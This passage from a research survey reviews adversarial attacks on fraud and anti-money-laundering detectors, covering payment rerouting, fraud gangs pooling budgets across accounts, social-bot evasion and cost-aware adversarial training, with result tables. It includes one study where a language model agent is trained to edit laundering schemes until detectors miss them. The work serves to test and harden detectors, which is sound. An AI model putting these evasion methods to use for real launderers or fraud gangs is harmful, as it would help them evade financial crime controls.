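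Part of this damage may be an artifact of the scoring. The labels record which patterns each account belongs to, and rerouting can break or create a pattern. The published formulas compare the detector's predictions with the original labels, so a detector would lose points for correctly reporting that a cycle is gone. If the test used the original labels throughout, even a perfect detector would score below 100% under attack.

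### Rerouting among criminal accounts

The IBM tests avoid this problem because an illicit payment keeps its label when it is rerouted. Heijmans and colleagues define a criminal account as one that sends or receives at least one illicit payment at any time in the data. The attacker can reroute only illicit payments, and only to other criminal accounts. In the dataset with more laundering, the test period has 1,611 illicit payments and 6,357 possible recipients. These form about ten million pairs, few enough for the attack to include them all without changing blocks. These tests don't use the cycle penalty.

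The main detector, Multi-GIN, is a GNN adapted for multigraphs. When the attacker rerouted at most 5% of the illicit payments, the detector's PR-AUC fell by less than 5% of its original value, but rerouting half of them lowered it by up to a fifth (for example, from 0.60 to 0.48). Random rerouting under the same rules did much less damage.

When the attacker rerouted half the illicit payments, the performance of another network, Multi-PNA, fell by only about 3% on the dataset with more laundering, compared with 2% for random rerouting. On the other dataset, it fell by about 24%, compared with 4% for random rerouting. The results therefore depend heavily on both the model and the data.

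The detector would have looked far weaker if the attacker could reroute any payment to any account. Rerouting 10% of all payments lowered Multi-GIN's PR-AUC by 39% to 70% across four IBM datasets, and even random rerouting lowered it by 19% to 64%. But on the smaller of the two datasets above, 10% of the test payments is about 86,000, more than 50 times the number of illicit ones, and no launderer could redirect that many payments between other people's accounts.

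Adversarial training also helped on the IBM data. After training against attacks that rerouted 20% of illicit payments, Multi-GIN lost about as much performance when the learned attack rerouted 50% as the original model lost to random rerouting. PR-AUC without an attack changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. But the researchers tested the defence only against the kind of attack used in training. They also used only one trained model per dataset for each setting, so repeating the training might give a different result.

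### What a priced version would need

The attacker in these tests knows the detector's weights, every payment in the graph and which payments are illicit. A real launderer would normally see only the accounts in one scheme. In the tests, all 6,357 criminal accounts can also cooperate, although they may belong to unrelated schemes.

The attack also doesn't check that the money still reaches its destination. Suppose A sends $9,000 to B, and B sends it on to D. If the attack reroutes the first payment to C, B's payment to D stays in the data even though B never received the money, and C keeps $9,000 that should have gone to D. A real launderer would need another payment from C to D, which adds to the cost and gives the detector another edge to examine.

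The budget counts a $50 payment and a $9,000 payment equally, and a trusted account costs no more to use than a new mule. A priced version would give each combination of payment and new recipient a cost cⱼᵢ that covers fees, delay, the mule's share and any extra payments needed. The budget would then limit the expected cost:

Σⱼ pⱼ Σᵢ Qⱼᵢ cⱼᵢ ≤ B

Suppose C's owner would keep $450 of the $9,000 and D's owner would keep $900. With the probabilities in the earlier table, the expected cost is 0.4 × (0.75 × $450 + 0.25 × $900) = $225. If Q is fixed, projection still works, but it subtracts more from the probabilities of expensive changes. The final draws would have to stay within the dollar budget. As with the reused card in the $267 example, pricing each payment separately would count the cost of setting up a mule account more than once.

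A rerouting attack that accounts for cost could work without gradients, like the graph searches in earlier sections. *πCreds* (2026) describes an attack that adds a fixed number of transactions to a person's history to mislead a model that issues credentials. It starts with copies of the cheapest transaction, then repeatedly tries replacing one with another that keeps the total cost within the budget, and keeps the replacement if it increases the model's error. A similar search could choose new routes for illicit payments.

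Rerouting is only one of a launderer's options. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models launderers who see which accounts the authorities freeze and respond by splitting payments, changing their timing, using other intermediaries or replacing accounts. Each response costs more the further it departs from the launderer's preferred plan. The model treats this cost as a general function, so someone would still have to estimate the actual costs.

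Rerouting also depends on whether alternative routes exist. Li and Laux (2026), in *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering*, studied chains of Bitcoin payments from illicit to legitimate addresses. When they removed the intermediaries that a model rated most suspicious, many chains broke and had no alternative path. Assuming that any criminal account can replace any other may therefore overstate the attacker's options. However, the data only recorded past payments. A launderer who expected to lose an address could create another, so the lack of an alternative route in the record doesn't mean that none was possible.

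### Editing a whole laundering scheme

In *TransXion*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) let a language model agent edit groups of illicit payments. The agent can add intermediaries, split or merge accounts, and change amounts and times. It tries several sequences of edits on each group. A detector scores the results, and training reinforces the sequences that reduce the detector's performance more than the others do.

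The table shows average precision, the usual estimate of PR-AUC, on the original IBM data and three edited versions.

| Version of the data | Multi-GIN | XGBoost (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.638 | 0.376 |
| Edited by an untrained agent | 0.538 | 0.401 |
| Edited by an agent trained against a detector | 0.512 | 0.328 |
| Edited by an agent trained against boosted trees | 0.430 | Not reported |

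The untrained agent made laundering easier for XGBoost to find, so changing a scheme without feedback can backfire. The agent trained against boosted trees lowered the score of Multi-GIN, a different type of model, by a third. This suggests that an attacker may not need access to the bank's own detector.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Heijmans and colleagues. Chen and colleagues wanted to build a harder benchmark, and appear to have both trained and tested the detectors on the edited data. If so, the detectors did worse even after training on examples of the new schemes. But Chen and colleagues assign no costs to the edits, and none of the listed rules requires the full sum to reach its destination.

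### Evidence that launderers adapt

The clearest evidence concerns simple thresholds. Since 1970, US law has required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. By the mid-1980s, criminals were splitting large sums into smaller ones to avoid these reports, and Congress banned the practice in 1986. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) recounts this history and tests whether launderers also adapt to thresholds that banks keep secret.

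Launderers face a trade-off much like those in earlier sections. One large payment is more likely to trigger an alert, while many small ones take more work and money to manage. A launderer who knew the threshold would want to keep payments just below it, which would leave more payments than expected there and fewer above it.

To look for this pattern, Jensen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the payment sizes further from the threshold and used the curve to predict how many payments would fall near it. Suppose the curve predicts that 4% of payments fall just below the threshold and 3% just above, but the real shares are 4.3% and 2.9%. The excess of 0.3 percentage points below the threshold and the shortfall of 0.1 above it add up to 0.4 points of suspected splitting.

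They applied the test to about 300,000 payments of two types from 2019 at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with around 440,000 clients, and found no evidence of splitting. The bank later dropped one of the thresholds, and the sizes of those payments in the month before the change didn't differ significantly from those a year later.

The test can miss payment splitting when it is rare. In simulations, it always detected splitting that affected 0.5% of payments. When splitting affected 0.1%, the test missed it in the smaller group of payments, while two of the test's three versions detected it in the larger group. In the IBM data, about 0.05% to 0.12% of payments are illicit. If laundering was that rare at Spar Nord, every launderer there could have been splitting payments without the test detecting it.

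The test also assumes that launderers who split payments keep each one between roughly half the threshold and the threshold. Much smaller payments would not add to the excess the test measures. Launderers can aim just below a secret threshold only if they know it, so the result is better evidence of whether Spar Nord's thresholds had leaked than of whether its criminal clients would have used them.

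## Attacks shared among many accounts

Most of the attacks on links described so far give each fraudulent record its own budget, but one group often runs many accounts and can pool its money. Suppose a detector flags 20 accounts from one group, and a convincing new account costs $5 to set up. If the new account helps only one of them evade the detector, that evasion costs $5, but if it links to all 20 and helps them all, each evasion costs 25 cents. The group can also spend nothing on accounts that already pass, or sacrifice some accounts to protect others.

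### Accomplices, hijacked accounts and strangers

Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, attacked detectors that spread suspicion scores through a network. Their main target, LinLBP, gives known fraudsters a positive starting score, known honest users an equally large negative one, and everyone else zero. It repeatedly recalculates each user's score as their starting score plus a fixed fraction of their friends' total score. Users who end up below zero are classified as honest.

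Suppose the fraction is 0.1, and an unlabelled fake account has three accomplices with scores of +0.5 and one honest friend with a score of −0.5. Its score is 0.1 × (1.5 − 0.5) = +0.1. Three more honest friends would lower it to 0.1 × (1.5 − 2) = −0.05, and the account would pass. Its negative score would also lower its accomplices' scores, so disguising one account helps the others.

In the main tests, the attacker wants to protect 100 fake accounts and can use other fake accounts to support them. The attack looks for the cheapest set of added and removed links that makes all 100 pass, with at most 20 changes per account. Like the rerouting attack in the last section, it searches with fractional changes, which it then rounds. Wang and Gong tried three price lists:

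- **Equal:** every change costs 1.
- **Uniform:** each possible link has a random price between 1 and 10.
- **Categorical:** changing a link between two fake accounts costs 1, a link to a hijacked honest account costs 10, and a link to any other honest account costs 100.

These numbers are meant to simulate different situations, not to estimate real prices. The table shows results for 100 linked fake accounts, all of which the detector caught before the attack.

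| Graph | Equal: evaded (total cost) | Uniform | Categorical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 94% (1,980) | 94% (2,184) | 68% (25,349) |
| Enron e-mail | 100% (2,000) | 99% (2,820) | 92% (18,237) |
| Epinions reviewers | 99% (2,000) | 94% (2,128) | 88% (17,741) |
| Twitter | 88% (1,997) | 86% (3,102) | 85% (29,800) |

Only the Twitter graph contains real fraudulent accounts, which Twitter had suspended. For the other three, Wang and Gong copied the honest network, labelled the copy fraudulent and joined the two with 10,000 random links.

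The attack exploits price differences. A random link on the uniform list costs 5.5 on average, but the attack's changes cost only 1.1 to 1.6 each on average. Its total costs are still poor estimates of the minimal adversarial cost. With equal prices, the attack made nearly all of the 2,000 changes it was allowed, because its settings gave far more weight to evasion than to reducing cost. A more economical attack might have evaded the detector with fewer changes.

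The categorical prices also overstate the cost of attacks that share accounts. On Enron, the average change cost about 10, which suggests that most new links went to the 100 hijacked accounts, although a mix of very low-cost and very high-cost links could give the same average. If most links did go to hijacked accounts, each of those accounts was linked to about 15 of the protected ones. At 10 per link, that costs 150, even though the attacker hijacks the account only once. If the hijacking cost 10 and each link another 1, the total would be 25.

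Hiding a connected group of accounts was easier than hiding scattered ones. On Facebook, when every change cost the same, 94% of the connected accounts evaded the LinLBP detector, compared with 78% of accounts chosen at random. The same changes were less effective against a GNN, which missed 54% of the connected accounts. A rival attack designed for that GNN raised its miss rate to 64%, but LinLBP missed only 22% under that attack.

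### Adding records that help a whole gang

An outsider often can't change existing links but can create new records. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, studied gangs that add records to make their existing fraudulent ones look honest. Their attack, MonTi, doesn't need access to the detector. It uses the graph and some of its labels to train a substitute model, and then works as follows:

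1. It collects records near the gang's own in the graph. If there are too many, a learned scoring rule picks the most useful ones.
2. A transformer, a neural network that relates every item in a set to every other, takes in the gang's records, these nearby records and blank placeholders for the new ones.
3. The network produces the features and links of all the new records together. Numeric features must stay between the lowest and highest values in the data.
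4. Each new record gets one link to a gang member. The remaining links go wherever the network scores them highest, so one new record can have many links and another only one.

Training penalizes the attack for each gang member whose fraud score exceeds its honest score. Once a member's fraud score no longer exceeds its honest score, lowering the fraud score further doesn't reduce the penalty.

The budget limits the number of new records and new links. For insurance claims, a gang can add about one new record for every five in its neighbourhood, which includes its own records and their direct neighbours. The budget stops growing once that neighbourhood reaches the average size. New records can average no more links than the gang's own records, and that average is also capped. If neither cap applied, a gang with a neighbourhood of 50 claims and an average of seven links per claim could add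 10 claims and 70 links. Choi and colleagues count new records and links but don't assign them costs.

They used three datasets: GossipCop-S, which has 16,488 news articles linked by the users who tweeted them; 45,900 Yelp reviews; and LifeIns, which has 122,792 medical insurance claims from an unnamed company. They grouped the fraudulent records into gangs using the links or other information in each dataset. The next table shows the percentage of gang records that three specialised fraud detectors missed. PC-GNN selects which neighbours to use, as CARE-GNN does, while GAGA combines neighbours in groups. The substitute model was always a standard GNN.

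| Data | Detector | No attack | Best earlier attack | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 60.7 | 88.4 |
| News | PC-GNN | 55.6 | 66.3 | 89.4 |
| News | GAGA | 21.7 | 25.8 | 41.3 |
| Reviews | CARE-GNN | 29.8 | 34.8 | 55.6 |
| Reviews | PC-GNN | 59.1 | 63.6 | 94.2 |
| Reviews | GAGA | 28.0 | 28.8 | 29.6 |
| Insurance | CARE-GNN | 16.4 | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| Insurance | PC-GNN | 16.2 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
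| Insurance | GAGA | 15.7 | 23.4 | 27.3 |

MonTi did best in every case except against PC-GNN on the insurance data. Some of these detectors were weak even before the attack. On the reviews, PC-GNN caught only 41% of the gang records before the attack and 6% after it. GAGA's results on the reviews hardly changed.

Using a substitute model of the same type as the detector sometimes made the attack weaker. When the gang trained its attack on a CARE-GNN substitute, the real CARE-GNN missed 31.9% of the gang's reviews, compared with 55.6% when the substitute was a standard GNN. For PC-GNN, the figures were 69.9% and 94.2%. Knowing the detector's type can't make the best available attack weaker, so the lower figures reflect a weak search for attacks.

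Larger gangs did more damage. On the news data, CARE-GNN's miss rate rose from 48% to 59% for gangs with neighbourhoods of up to 10 articles, and from 55% to 99% for those with more than 1,000. However, the smallest gangs could add only one article while larger ones could add more, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of budget. This measure of size also counts direct neighbours, so a small gang with widely shared articles would count as large.

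Letting the attack divide links unevenly among the new records added less than two percentage points, and the features mattered more. When Choi and colleagues copied features from randomly chosen real articles instead of generating them, CARE-GNN still missed 78%, but GAGA missed 26%, compared with 44% under the full attack in the same test.

A gang may be unable to make some of these changes. In the news data, two articles are linked if several of the same users tweeted both. Linking a new article to ten old ones would take several accounts that tweet all eleven, and those tweets would also link the old articles to one another. The attack leaves out these extra links. It also incurs no penalty if the detector catches the new records, although a real gang would lose whatever it had spent on them.

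### Spending the budget on a few members

A gang with a shared budget can also choose which of its members to help. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim prove that this makes a shared budget at least as damaging as equal separate budgets, and often much more damaging.

Suppose the only useful change costs 2 and each record has a budget of 1. If the budgets can't be shared, no record can be changed, and the detector's AUC stays at, for example, 0.80. A gang that pools the same total budget can spend 2 on each of half its records and nothing on the rest. If attacking every record would lower the AUC to 0.20, attacking half of them lowers it to 0.50, halfway between 0.80 and 0.20.

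This works because AUC is an average over the fraudulent records. Each contributes the share of honest records that score below it, and attacking one doesn't change the others' contributions. Let A(B) be the AUC when every fraudulent record spends its own budget B as harmfully as possible. By giving some records one budget and the rest another, a gang can reach any point on the straight line between the two corresponding points on this curve. It can therefore lower AUC to the curve's lower convex envelope, which is the highest convex curve that never rises above it.

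The same reasoning shows how many members a gang must attack to spring the trust trap. If A₀ is the AUC of the graph-free counterpart, the share is

f = (A(0) − A₀) / (A(0) − A(B))

For logistic regression on YelpChi, AUC is 0.798 with links and 0.771 without. When identities are cheap and every fraudulent review has a budget of 2, the detector with links falls to 0.181. The share is therefore

f = (0.798 − 0.771) / (0.798 − 0.181) = 0.027 / 0.617 ≈ 4.4%

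The test data contain about 2,670 fraudulent reviews, so attacking 117 of them is enough. This costs 234 units, an average of less than 0.09 across all the fraudulent reviews, compared with about 5,340 units if the gang spent 2 on each. The formula assumes that the gang picks members at random, so a gang that picked the most vulnerable members would need fewer.

The share is small mainly because links improved the detector so little. The other 95.6% of fraudulent reviews keep their original scores, so the result doesn't mean that a gang can get all its reviews through for 234 units. The "gang" here is every fraudulent review in the test data, and separate groups that didn't pool their money could do less damage for the same total.

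The proof assumes that changing one record's links doesn't affect any other record's score. A new link can break this assumption, because the record at its other end also gains a neighbour. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim therefore applied all the changes together and rescored every record. The resulting AUC differed from the prediction by at most 0.009.

They also tested a coordination cost, which the gang pays for each member it attacks. The table shows AUC on YelpChi with cheap identities.

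| Detector | Coordination cost | Average budget 0.5 | Average budget 1 | Average budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-GCN | 0 | 0.673 | 0.433 | 0.048 |
| R-GCN | 1 | 0.756 | 0.594 | 0.283 |
| Boosted trees | 0 | 0.766 | 0.610 | 0.421 |
| Boosted trees | 1 | 0.825 | 0.710 | 0.526 |

Without links, the corresponding network scores 0.835 and the trees 0.933, so every result in the table is below the graph-free score. Coordination costs reduce the damage but don't prevent the trap. The gang can also decide whom to help without the detector's own scores. When it used a substitute model, the R-GCN's AUC at the largest budget and no coordination cost was 0.088, compared with 0.048 when it used the detector's scores.

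### Fake accounts and social bots

In another test, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim let the attacker create 1,000 fake records by copying the features of honest ones with small changes. Creating the fakes uses none of the attacker's budget, but each link to one uses 1 unit. With a budget of 2, the trees' AUC on YelpChi fell to 0.058, compared with 0.444 when the attacker could link only to existing records.

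Part of that difference comes from the link costs. A same-user link costs 2 to an existing review but 1 to a fake, so the same budget allows twice as many links to fakes. On Tolokers, where a link costs 1 in both tests, the fakes made little difference to the trees, which scored 0.541 with them and 0.538 without.

Researchers have also added accounts to attack social bot detectors. Kulynych and colleagues disguised a Twitter bot by changing its own features, whereas Wang (2023), in *My Brother Helps Me*, placed a new bot near the one being protected. Wang's attack needs no information about the detector. It generates the new bot in the GNN's internal representation, and a separate module converts it back into ordinary account features.

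Wang tested four common GNN designs on two Twitter datasets, Cresci-2015 and TwiBot-22. The attack succeeded more than 73% of the time, and the detectors caught fewer than 13% of the added bots. If each new bot cost $10 and served only one target, a success would cost at most $10/0.73, or about $13.70. Reusing bots that escape detection would lower that cost, but the reported success rate doesn't show whether one new bot could protect several others.

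*RoBCtrl* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose how bots under the attacker's control interact with other accounts. It argues that gradient attacks are useless here because an attacker can't see the detector's design or the full graph. It also criticises general attacks on GNNs for ignoring differences in bots' influence and limits on the attacker's resources. Influence and resources are related because a bot with many followers probably takes more resources to build and is a greater loss if removed. Wang's attack, two years earlier, was designed specifically for social-bot detectors, although *RoBCtrl* says that no previous attack was.

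### Pricing accounts as well as links

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim describe *Value at Adversarial Risk* (Liao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) as work on attackers who pay for each node, in graphs with only one kind of link. A price per node suits a gang that pays once to open or hijack an account and then uses it many times, while a price per link suits actions that cost something each time, such as writing a review.

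A shared attack often needs both:

total cost = (number of accounts × price per account) + (number of links × price per link)

Suppose a new account costs $5 and each link from it costs 10 cents. One account linked to 20 gang members costs $7, or 35 cents per member. Creating a separate account for each member costs $102 in total, or $5.10 per member. If only links were counted, the two plans would appear to cost the same, since each uses 20.

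Sharing has a drawback for the gang, because it gives many fraudulent records the same neighbours. To test how visible this is, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim changed the links of every fraudulent record, trained the detectors on the altered graph, and then ran a second attack for the fraudulent test records with a budget of 2. The added links went to the few records that looked most honest in one version, and to many different honest records in the other. The table shows AUC after the second attack.

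| Graph and detector | Without links | Links to the same few records | Links to many records |
|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi, R-GCN | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.601 |
| YelpChi, trees | 0.933 | 0.968 | 0.866 |
| Tolokers, R-GCN | 0.731 | 0.995 | 0.722 |
| Tolokers, trees | 0.729 | 0.984 | 0.667 |
| FDCompCN, R-GCN | 0.702 | 0.777 | 0.006 |
| FDCompCN, trees | 0.794 | 0.991 | 0.859 |

When the links led to the same few records, these detectors learned to treat that pattern as a sign of fraud and outperformed their graph-free counterparts in all six cases, compared with only one case when the links were spread out. This defence needs labelled examples of the pattern, so it may not catch a gang the first time it uses a shared account. To avoid detection after that, the gang would have to spread its links over more accounts and lose part of the saving.

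## Training detectors against budgeted and profit-seeking attackers

The detectors in the last test learned to recognise a gang's shared links because their training data contained examples of them. Adversarial training creates such examples on purpose. At each step, an attack alters a batch of training records as harmfully as its budget allows, and the model adjusts its weights to classify the altered versions correctly. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average over all records of

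max loss(f_θ(x′), y), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε

where y is the correct label and ε is the attacker's budget. The model changes after every step, so the attack has to start again each time.

### Why graph search is too slow for training

A graph search scores thousands of versions of one record. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) put the time at 1 to 10 seconds per record in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, a follow-up to their paper on cost and utility. At that rate, one training pass through 100,000 records would take between 28 hours and 12 days, and the 400 passes used for the card-payment models in the earlier paper would take between 15 months and almost 13 years. Running searches in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

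In the first paper, Kireev and colleagues therefore use graph search only to test finished models. During training they use projected gradient descent, with 20 steps on batches of 2,048 records. This method needs inputs that can change smoothly and a limit it can easily pull them back to, and it has neither when prices are set for whole changes.

The first fix is to let the 0-or-1 columns that represent a category take fractional values. The cost of changing a category then becomes

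relaxed cost = price of the cheapest change × ½ × total change in the columns

Suppose an attacker pays $20 to replace a Visa card with a Mastercard and $35 to replace it with an American Express. Either swap turns one column off and another on, a total change of 2, so the relaxed cost of either is $20 × ½ × 2 = $20. This is correct for the Mastercard and $15 too low for the American Express. Because the relaxed cost is never higher than the real cost, every attack a real attacker can afford stays within the limit.

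Numeric features can have one price for an increase and another for a decrease. If the price isn't proportional to the change, transforming the feature can make it proportional. In the home-loan data, for example, the model receives the outside credit score x as log₂(1 − x), which falls by 1 with each $10,000 credit-sharing arrangement.

After each gradient step, the method projects the change onto a weighted L1 ball, the set of all changes whose total relaxed cost is within the budget. If wᵢ is the price per unit of feature i and δᵢ is the proposed change, the projected change keeps its direction and has the size

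max(|δᵢ| − λwᵢ, 0)

with λ just large enough to meet the budget. Suppose a step would raise one feature by 4 units at $1 each and another by 3 units at $3 each. That costs $13, and the budget is $8. With λ = 0.5, the changes shrink to 3.5 and 1.5 units, which cost exactly $8. The second feature is three times as expensive, so it loses three times as much. Kireev and colleagues prove that the projection never reverses a change, so the method knows in advance whether to use the price of an increase or of a decrease.

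The relaxation also allows records that can't exist. For $10, the attack can turn a Visa into a card that is half Visa and half Mastercard. The published formulas also don't keep the columns between 0 and 1, so with a $30 budget, the 20 steps could move the device-type columns by a total of 60 at a relaxed cost of only $3. A real change of device moves them by 2. A model trained to withstand such inputs may learn to ignore a feature it could safely have used.

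### A budget for each record

A profit-seeking attacker spends more on a record that brings in more. To train a detector against such an attacker, Kireev and colleagues change only the budget, replacing the fixed amount with the attacker's limit for each record, which is the gain minus the required profit margin τ. If the gain is below the margin, the budget is zero and training leaves the record unaltered.

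A higher margin weakens training because fewer records get a budget. With the margin τ at $50, the attacker can make no changes to card payments below $50 and any available change to those above $70.30, because no real evasion on this data costs more than $20.30.

### What a defence has to beat

Kireev and colleagues compare each defence with two simple models. One has no defence, and the other cannot use any feature the attacker can change, because those features are set to zero in both training and testing. The table gives their accuracy and that of a random baseline.

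| Data | No defence | Blind to manipulable features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.566 |
| Card payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.755 | 0.685 | 0.500 |
| Home loans (HomeCredit) | 0.680 | 0.556 | 0.501 |

No attack allowed by the assumed threat model can affect the blind model. A defence is therefore useful only if it is more accurate than the blind model and harder to evade than the undefended model.

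On the Twitter data, training a detector against attackers can hardly improve on removing the features they can change. Removing those features lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and stops attacks that succeeded about 80% of the time with a $1,000 budget, so Kireev and colleagues didn't train any defences for the bot detector. On the card payments, removing the three manipulable features lowers accuracy by 7 points. On the loans, the attacker can change 28 of the 33 features, and a model without them does little better than chance.

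The blind model is safe only against changes on the price list. In real card data, using a new card also resets counts and averages that are assumed to be fixed in this list, so a thief might still fool the model.

### When the defender guesses the attacker right or wrong

Cost-bounded training, which uses the same budget for every record, works as intended against attackers with a fixed budget. They make a substantial profit only if they spend more than the defender assumed. For example, an attacker with $1,000 still makes a high profit against a loan model trained for a $10 budget.

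Utility-bounded training, which sets the attacker's budget according to the gain, lowers the success rate and profit of profit-seeking attackers on payments and loans. On loans, even a margin of $1 million cut the success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. This is surprising because, at that margin, training alters only applications for more than $1 million. The model must have learned something from them that also protects smaller loans.

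A bank may not know which kind of attacker it faces, so Kireev and colleagues also tested each defence against the kind it was not trained for. Utility-bounded training made models on both datasets harder to attack on a fixed budget, especially when the margin was low. Cost-bounded training did worse against profit-seeking attackers. It helped on the card payments, but training against a $30 budget lowered accuracy so much that the blind model was the better choice. On the loans it barely helped, and profit-seeking attackers made more from a model trained against a $4,000 budget than from the undefended model.

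One possible reason is that an attacker with $4,000 can't improve the outside credit score, which costs $10,000 per step. A model trained against that budget would learn to rely less on features that are cheap to change and more on expensive ones. An attacker who expects to gain several hundred thousand dollars can easily afford to change the expensive ones. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

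The result also depends on counting the whole loan as the attacker's gain. If approval were worth $15,000 to an applicant, a profit-seeker's budget would be much closer to the $4,000 budget used in training. The gain assumed for card payments is more believable, and cost-bounded training didn't backfire there.

At equal accuracy, profit-seeking attackers consistently earned less against utility-bounded models. Against attackers with fixed budgets, cost-bounded training gave the better trade-off when budgets were small, and utility-bounded training did when they were largest. Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-bounded training for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's objective.

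When the attacker could also change a payment's amount, utility-bounded models still resisted attacks better than undefended ones, but stronger training, which uses a lower margin, no longer reliably improved protection. Some models trained with a high margin did better than models trained with a low one. Kireev and colleagues suggest this happened because training assumed a fixed gain.

All these tests used the greedy graph search, which can miss low-cost evasions. A defence may therefore look better than it is, especially on the loan data, where nobody computed the true minimum costs.

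### Growing trees that are expensive to evade

Gradient descent can't train boosted trees, which many fraud teams use. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead change how each tree chooses its splits. An expert rates the cost of raising and lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating sets how far the attacker can move the feature in that direction, so the possible versions of a record form a box around the original.

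A tree normally picks the threshold that best separates the two classes. Suppose four honest cases have values of 1, 2, 3 and 8 on some feature, and two frauds have values of 9 and 12. A threshold of 8.5 classifies all six correctly. But if anyone can raise the value by up to 1 or lower it by up to 2, the cases at 8 and 9 can cross the threshold, so only four of six are certain to stay on the correct side. A threshold of 5.5 misclassifies the honest case at 8, but no case can cross it, so five of six are correct with or without an attack.

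When many cases lie near a threshold, checking every combination of crossings would take too long, since 20 cases allow about a million combinations. Chen and colleagues go through these cases once and put each on whichever side makes the threshold score worse. They then choose the threshold that scores best under this treatment.

The example also shows that it matters who can move. Honest customers have no reason to evade the detector. If only the frauds can move, the ordinary threshold of 8.5 also gets five of six right under attack, and all six right when there is no attack. The method can account for this because the expert can give honest and fraudulent records different boxes.

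Chen and colleagues tested the method on links posted on Twitter, using about 296,000 for training and 127,000 for testing. The features describe the chain of redirects behind each link. One feature is the geographical distance the chain covers, which they rate as very costly to reduce but almost free to increase, so a box based on these ratings allows much larger increases than decreases. Of 19 models trained with different boxes, the best raised the average cost of evasion to 10.6 times that of an ordinary model.

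Unlike a greedy search, the attack in this test finds the exact minimum cost, so the result isn't due to a weak attack. It can take up to an hour per record, which is too slow to use in training. However, the costs are set by the sizes of the boxes, so 10.6 is a multiple of an assumed cost, not of a dollar amount. Larger boxes generally lowered accuracy and raised false alarms, and they didn't always make evasion more expensive.

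A box also doesn't limit the attacker's total spending. To include everything an attacker with $30 could do, it has to allow $30 of changes to every feature, so with three features it also includes combinations that cost $90. This is safe, but the tree loses accuracy by resisting attacks that no attacker in the assumed model can afford.

Accuracy can stay high despite such a loss when one class is rare. On a benchmark where 90% of cases belonged to one class, a random forest trained to resist equal changes to every feature was 92% accurate, but its AUC was only 0.75 because it seldom predicted the rare class.

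### Moving robustness from a neural network to trees

The follow-up by Kireev and colleagues uses another method to make trees robust. A neural network can learn an embedding, a short list of numbers, to replace each category, and trees can then use these embeddings as inputs. If an attacker can cheaply switch from one e-mail domain to another, similar embeddings for the two domains make the switch less useful.

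Training alternates between two steps. The first updates everything except the embeddings so that the network learns to classify ordinary records. The second updates only the embeddings to reduce errors on attacked records. Only the embeddings have to become robust, since the trees don't use the rest of the network.

The attack in this training is also more realistic than the earlier one. After each gradient step, it alternates between two projections, one onto the cost limit and one that keeps each feature's columns non-negative and adding up to 1. A payment can still be 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard, but the device columns can't move by 60. Each switch also has its own price instead of the price of the cheapest switch. Switching to a gmail.com address can cost almost nothing, while switching to rr.com is impossible because it is closed to new users. The follow-up reports that the looser relaxation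 in the first paper performed significantly worse.

Passing the embeddings directly to trees did little to make the trees robust, probably because a tree can put a threshold between two values however close they are. A further step therefore merges some embeddings, so that the trees can't tell those categories apart. This can keep more information than the blind model, which merges all of a feature's values by setting it to zero. Kireev and colleagues report that the resulting boosted trees and random forests resisted attacks with a money budget better than earlier methods did, and kept their high accuracy without adversarial training of their own.

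### Newer benchmarks

*FraudBench*, the most recent fraud benchmark, supports using adversarial training, though it did not test attackers with money budgets. Under its strictest rules, adversarial training raised a neural network's PR-AUC on simulated card payments from 0.501 to 0.577. It also helped on loans and online payments, as described earlier. Clipping unusually large or small values before scoring, a simpler defence, lowered PR-AUC on the same card payments to 0.326.

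Only the gain on loans is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Each setting had three runs, and the gains on the two payment datasets, 0.076 and 0.041, are not much larger than the standard deviations, which go up to 0.052. On loans, the model trained against the attack scored 0.316 under attack, slightly more than the 0.308 that the undefended model scored without an attack. Training may have improved the model generally, or the attack may have stopped working. The benchmark used the same attack for training and testing, so the natural next check would be to test on a different attack.

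Dyrmishi and colleagues recommend testing attacks on defended models and adapting them to the defence. The choice of attack can also change the result greatly. *FraudBench* reports that an undefended XGBoost model on anonymised card data kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under one black-box attack but fell to 0.002 under another, HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's decisions. HopSkipJump may have made larger changes, so the two figures aren't a fair comparison of the attacks' strength, but they show that doing well against one attack doesn't establish that a model is robust.

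Attacks of this kind can also produce valid records. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) adapted HopSkipJump and a similar method, BoundaryAttack, so that the altered records follow the table's logic, and found that this extra step added little time. HopSkipJump produced about four times as many evasions as BoundaryAttack, but its evasions were further from the original records.

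### Training detectors that use links

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim applied cost-aware training to record graphs. They trained an R-GCN normally for the first third of the run, then attacked it at regular intervals with the same prices and budget as in the final test. For boosted trees, they recalculated the neighbour averages of attacked frauds and retrained the trees. The table gives AUC under attack with low prices and a budget of 2.

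| Graph and detector | Ordinary training | Cost-aware training | Without links |
|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi, R-GCN | 0.043 | 0.679 | 0.836 |
| YelpChi, trees | 0.442 | 0.919 | 0.935 |
| Amazon, R-GCN | 0.739 | 0.892 | 0.975 |
| Amazon, trees | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| FDCompCN, R-GCN | 0.003 | 0.229 | 0.715 |
| FDCompCN, trees | 0.473 | 0.748 | 0.789 |
| S-FFSD, R-GCN | 0.325 | 0.686 | 0.788 |
| S-FFSD, trees | 0.551 | 0.702 | 0.845 |
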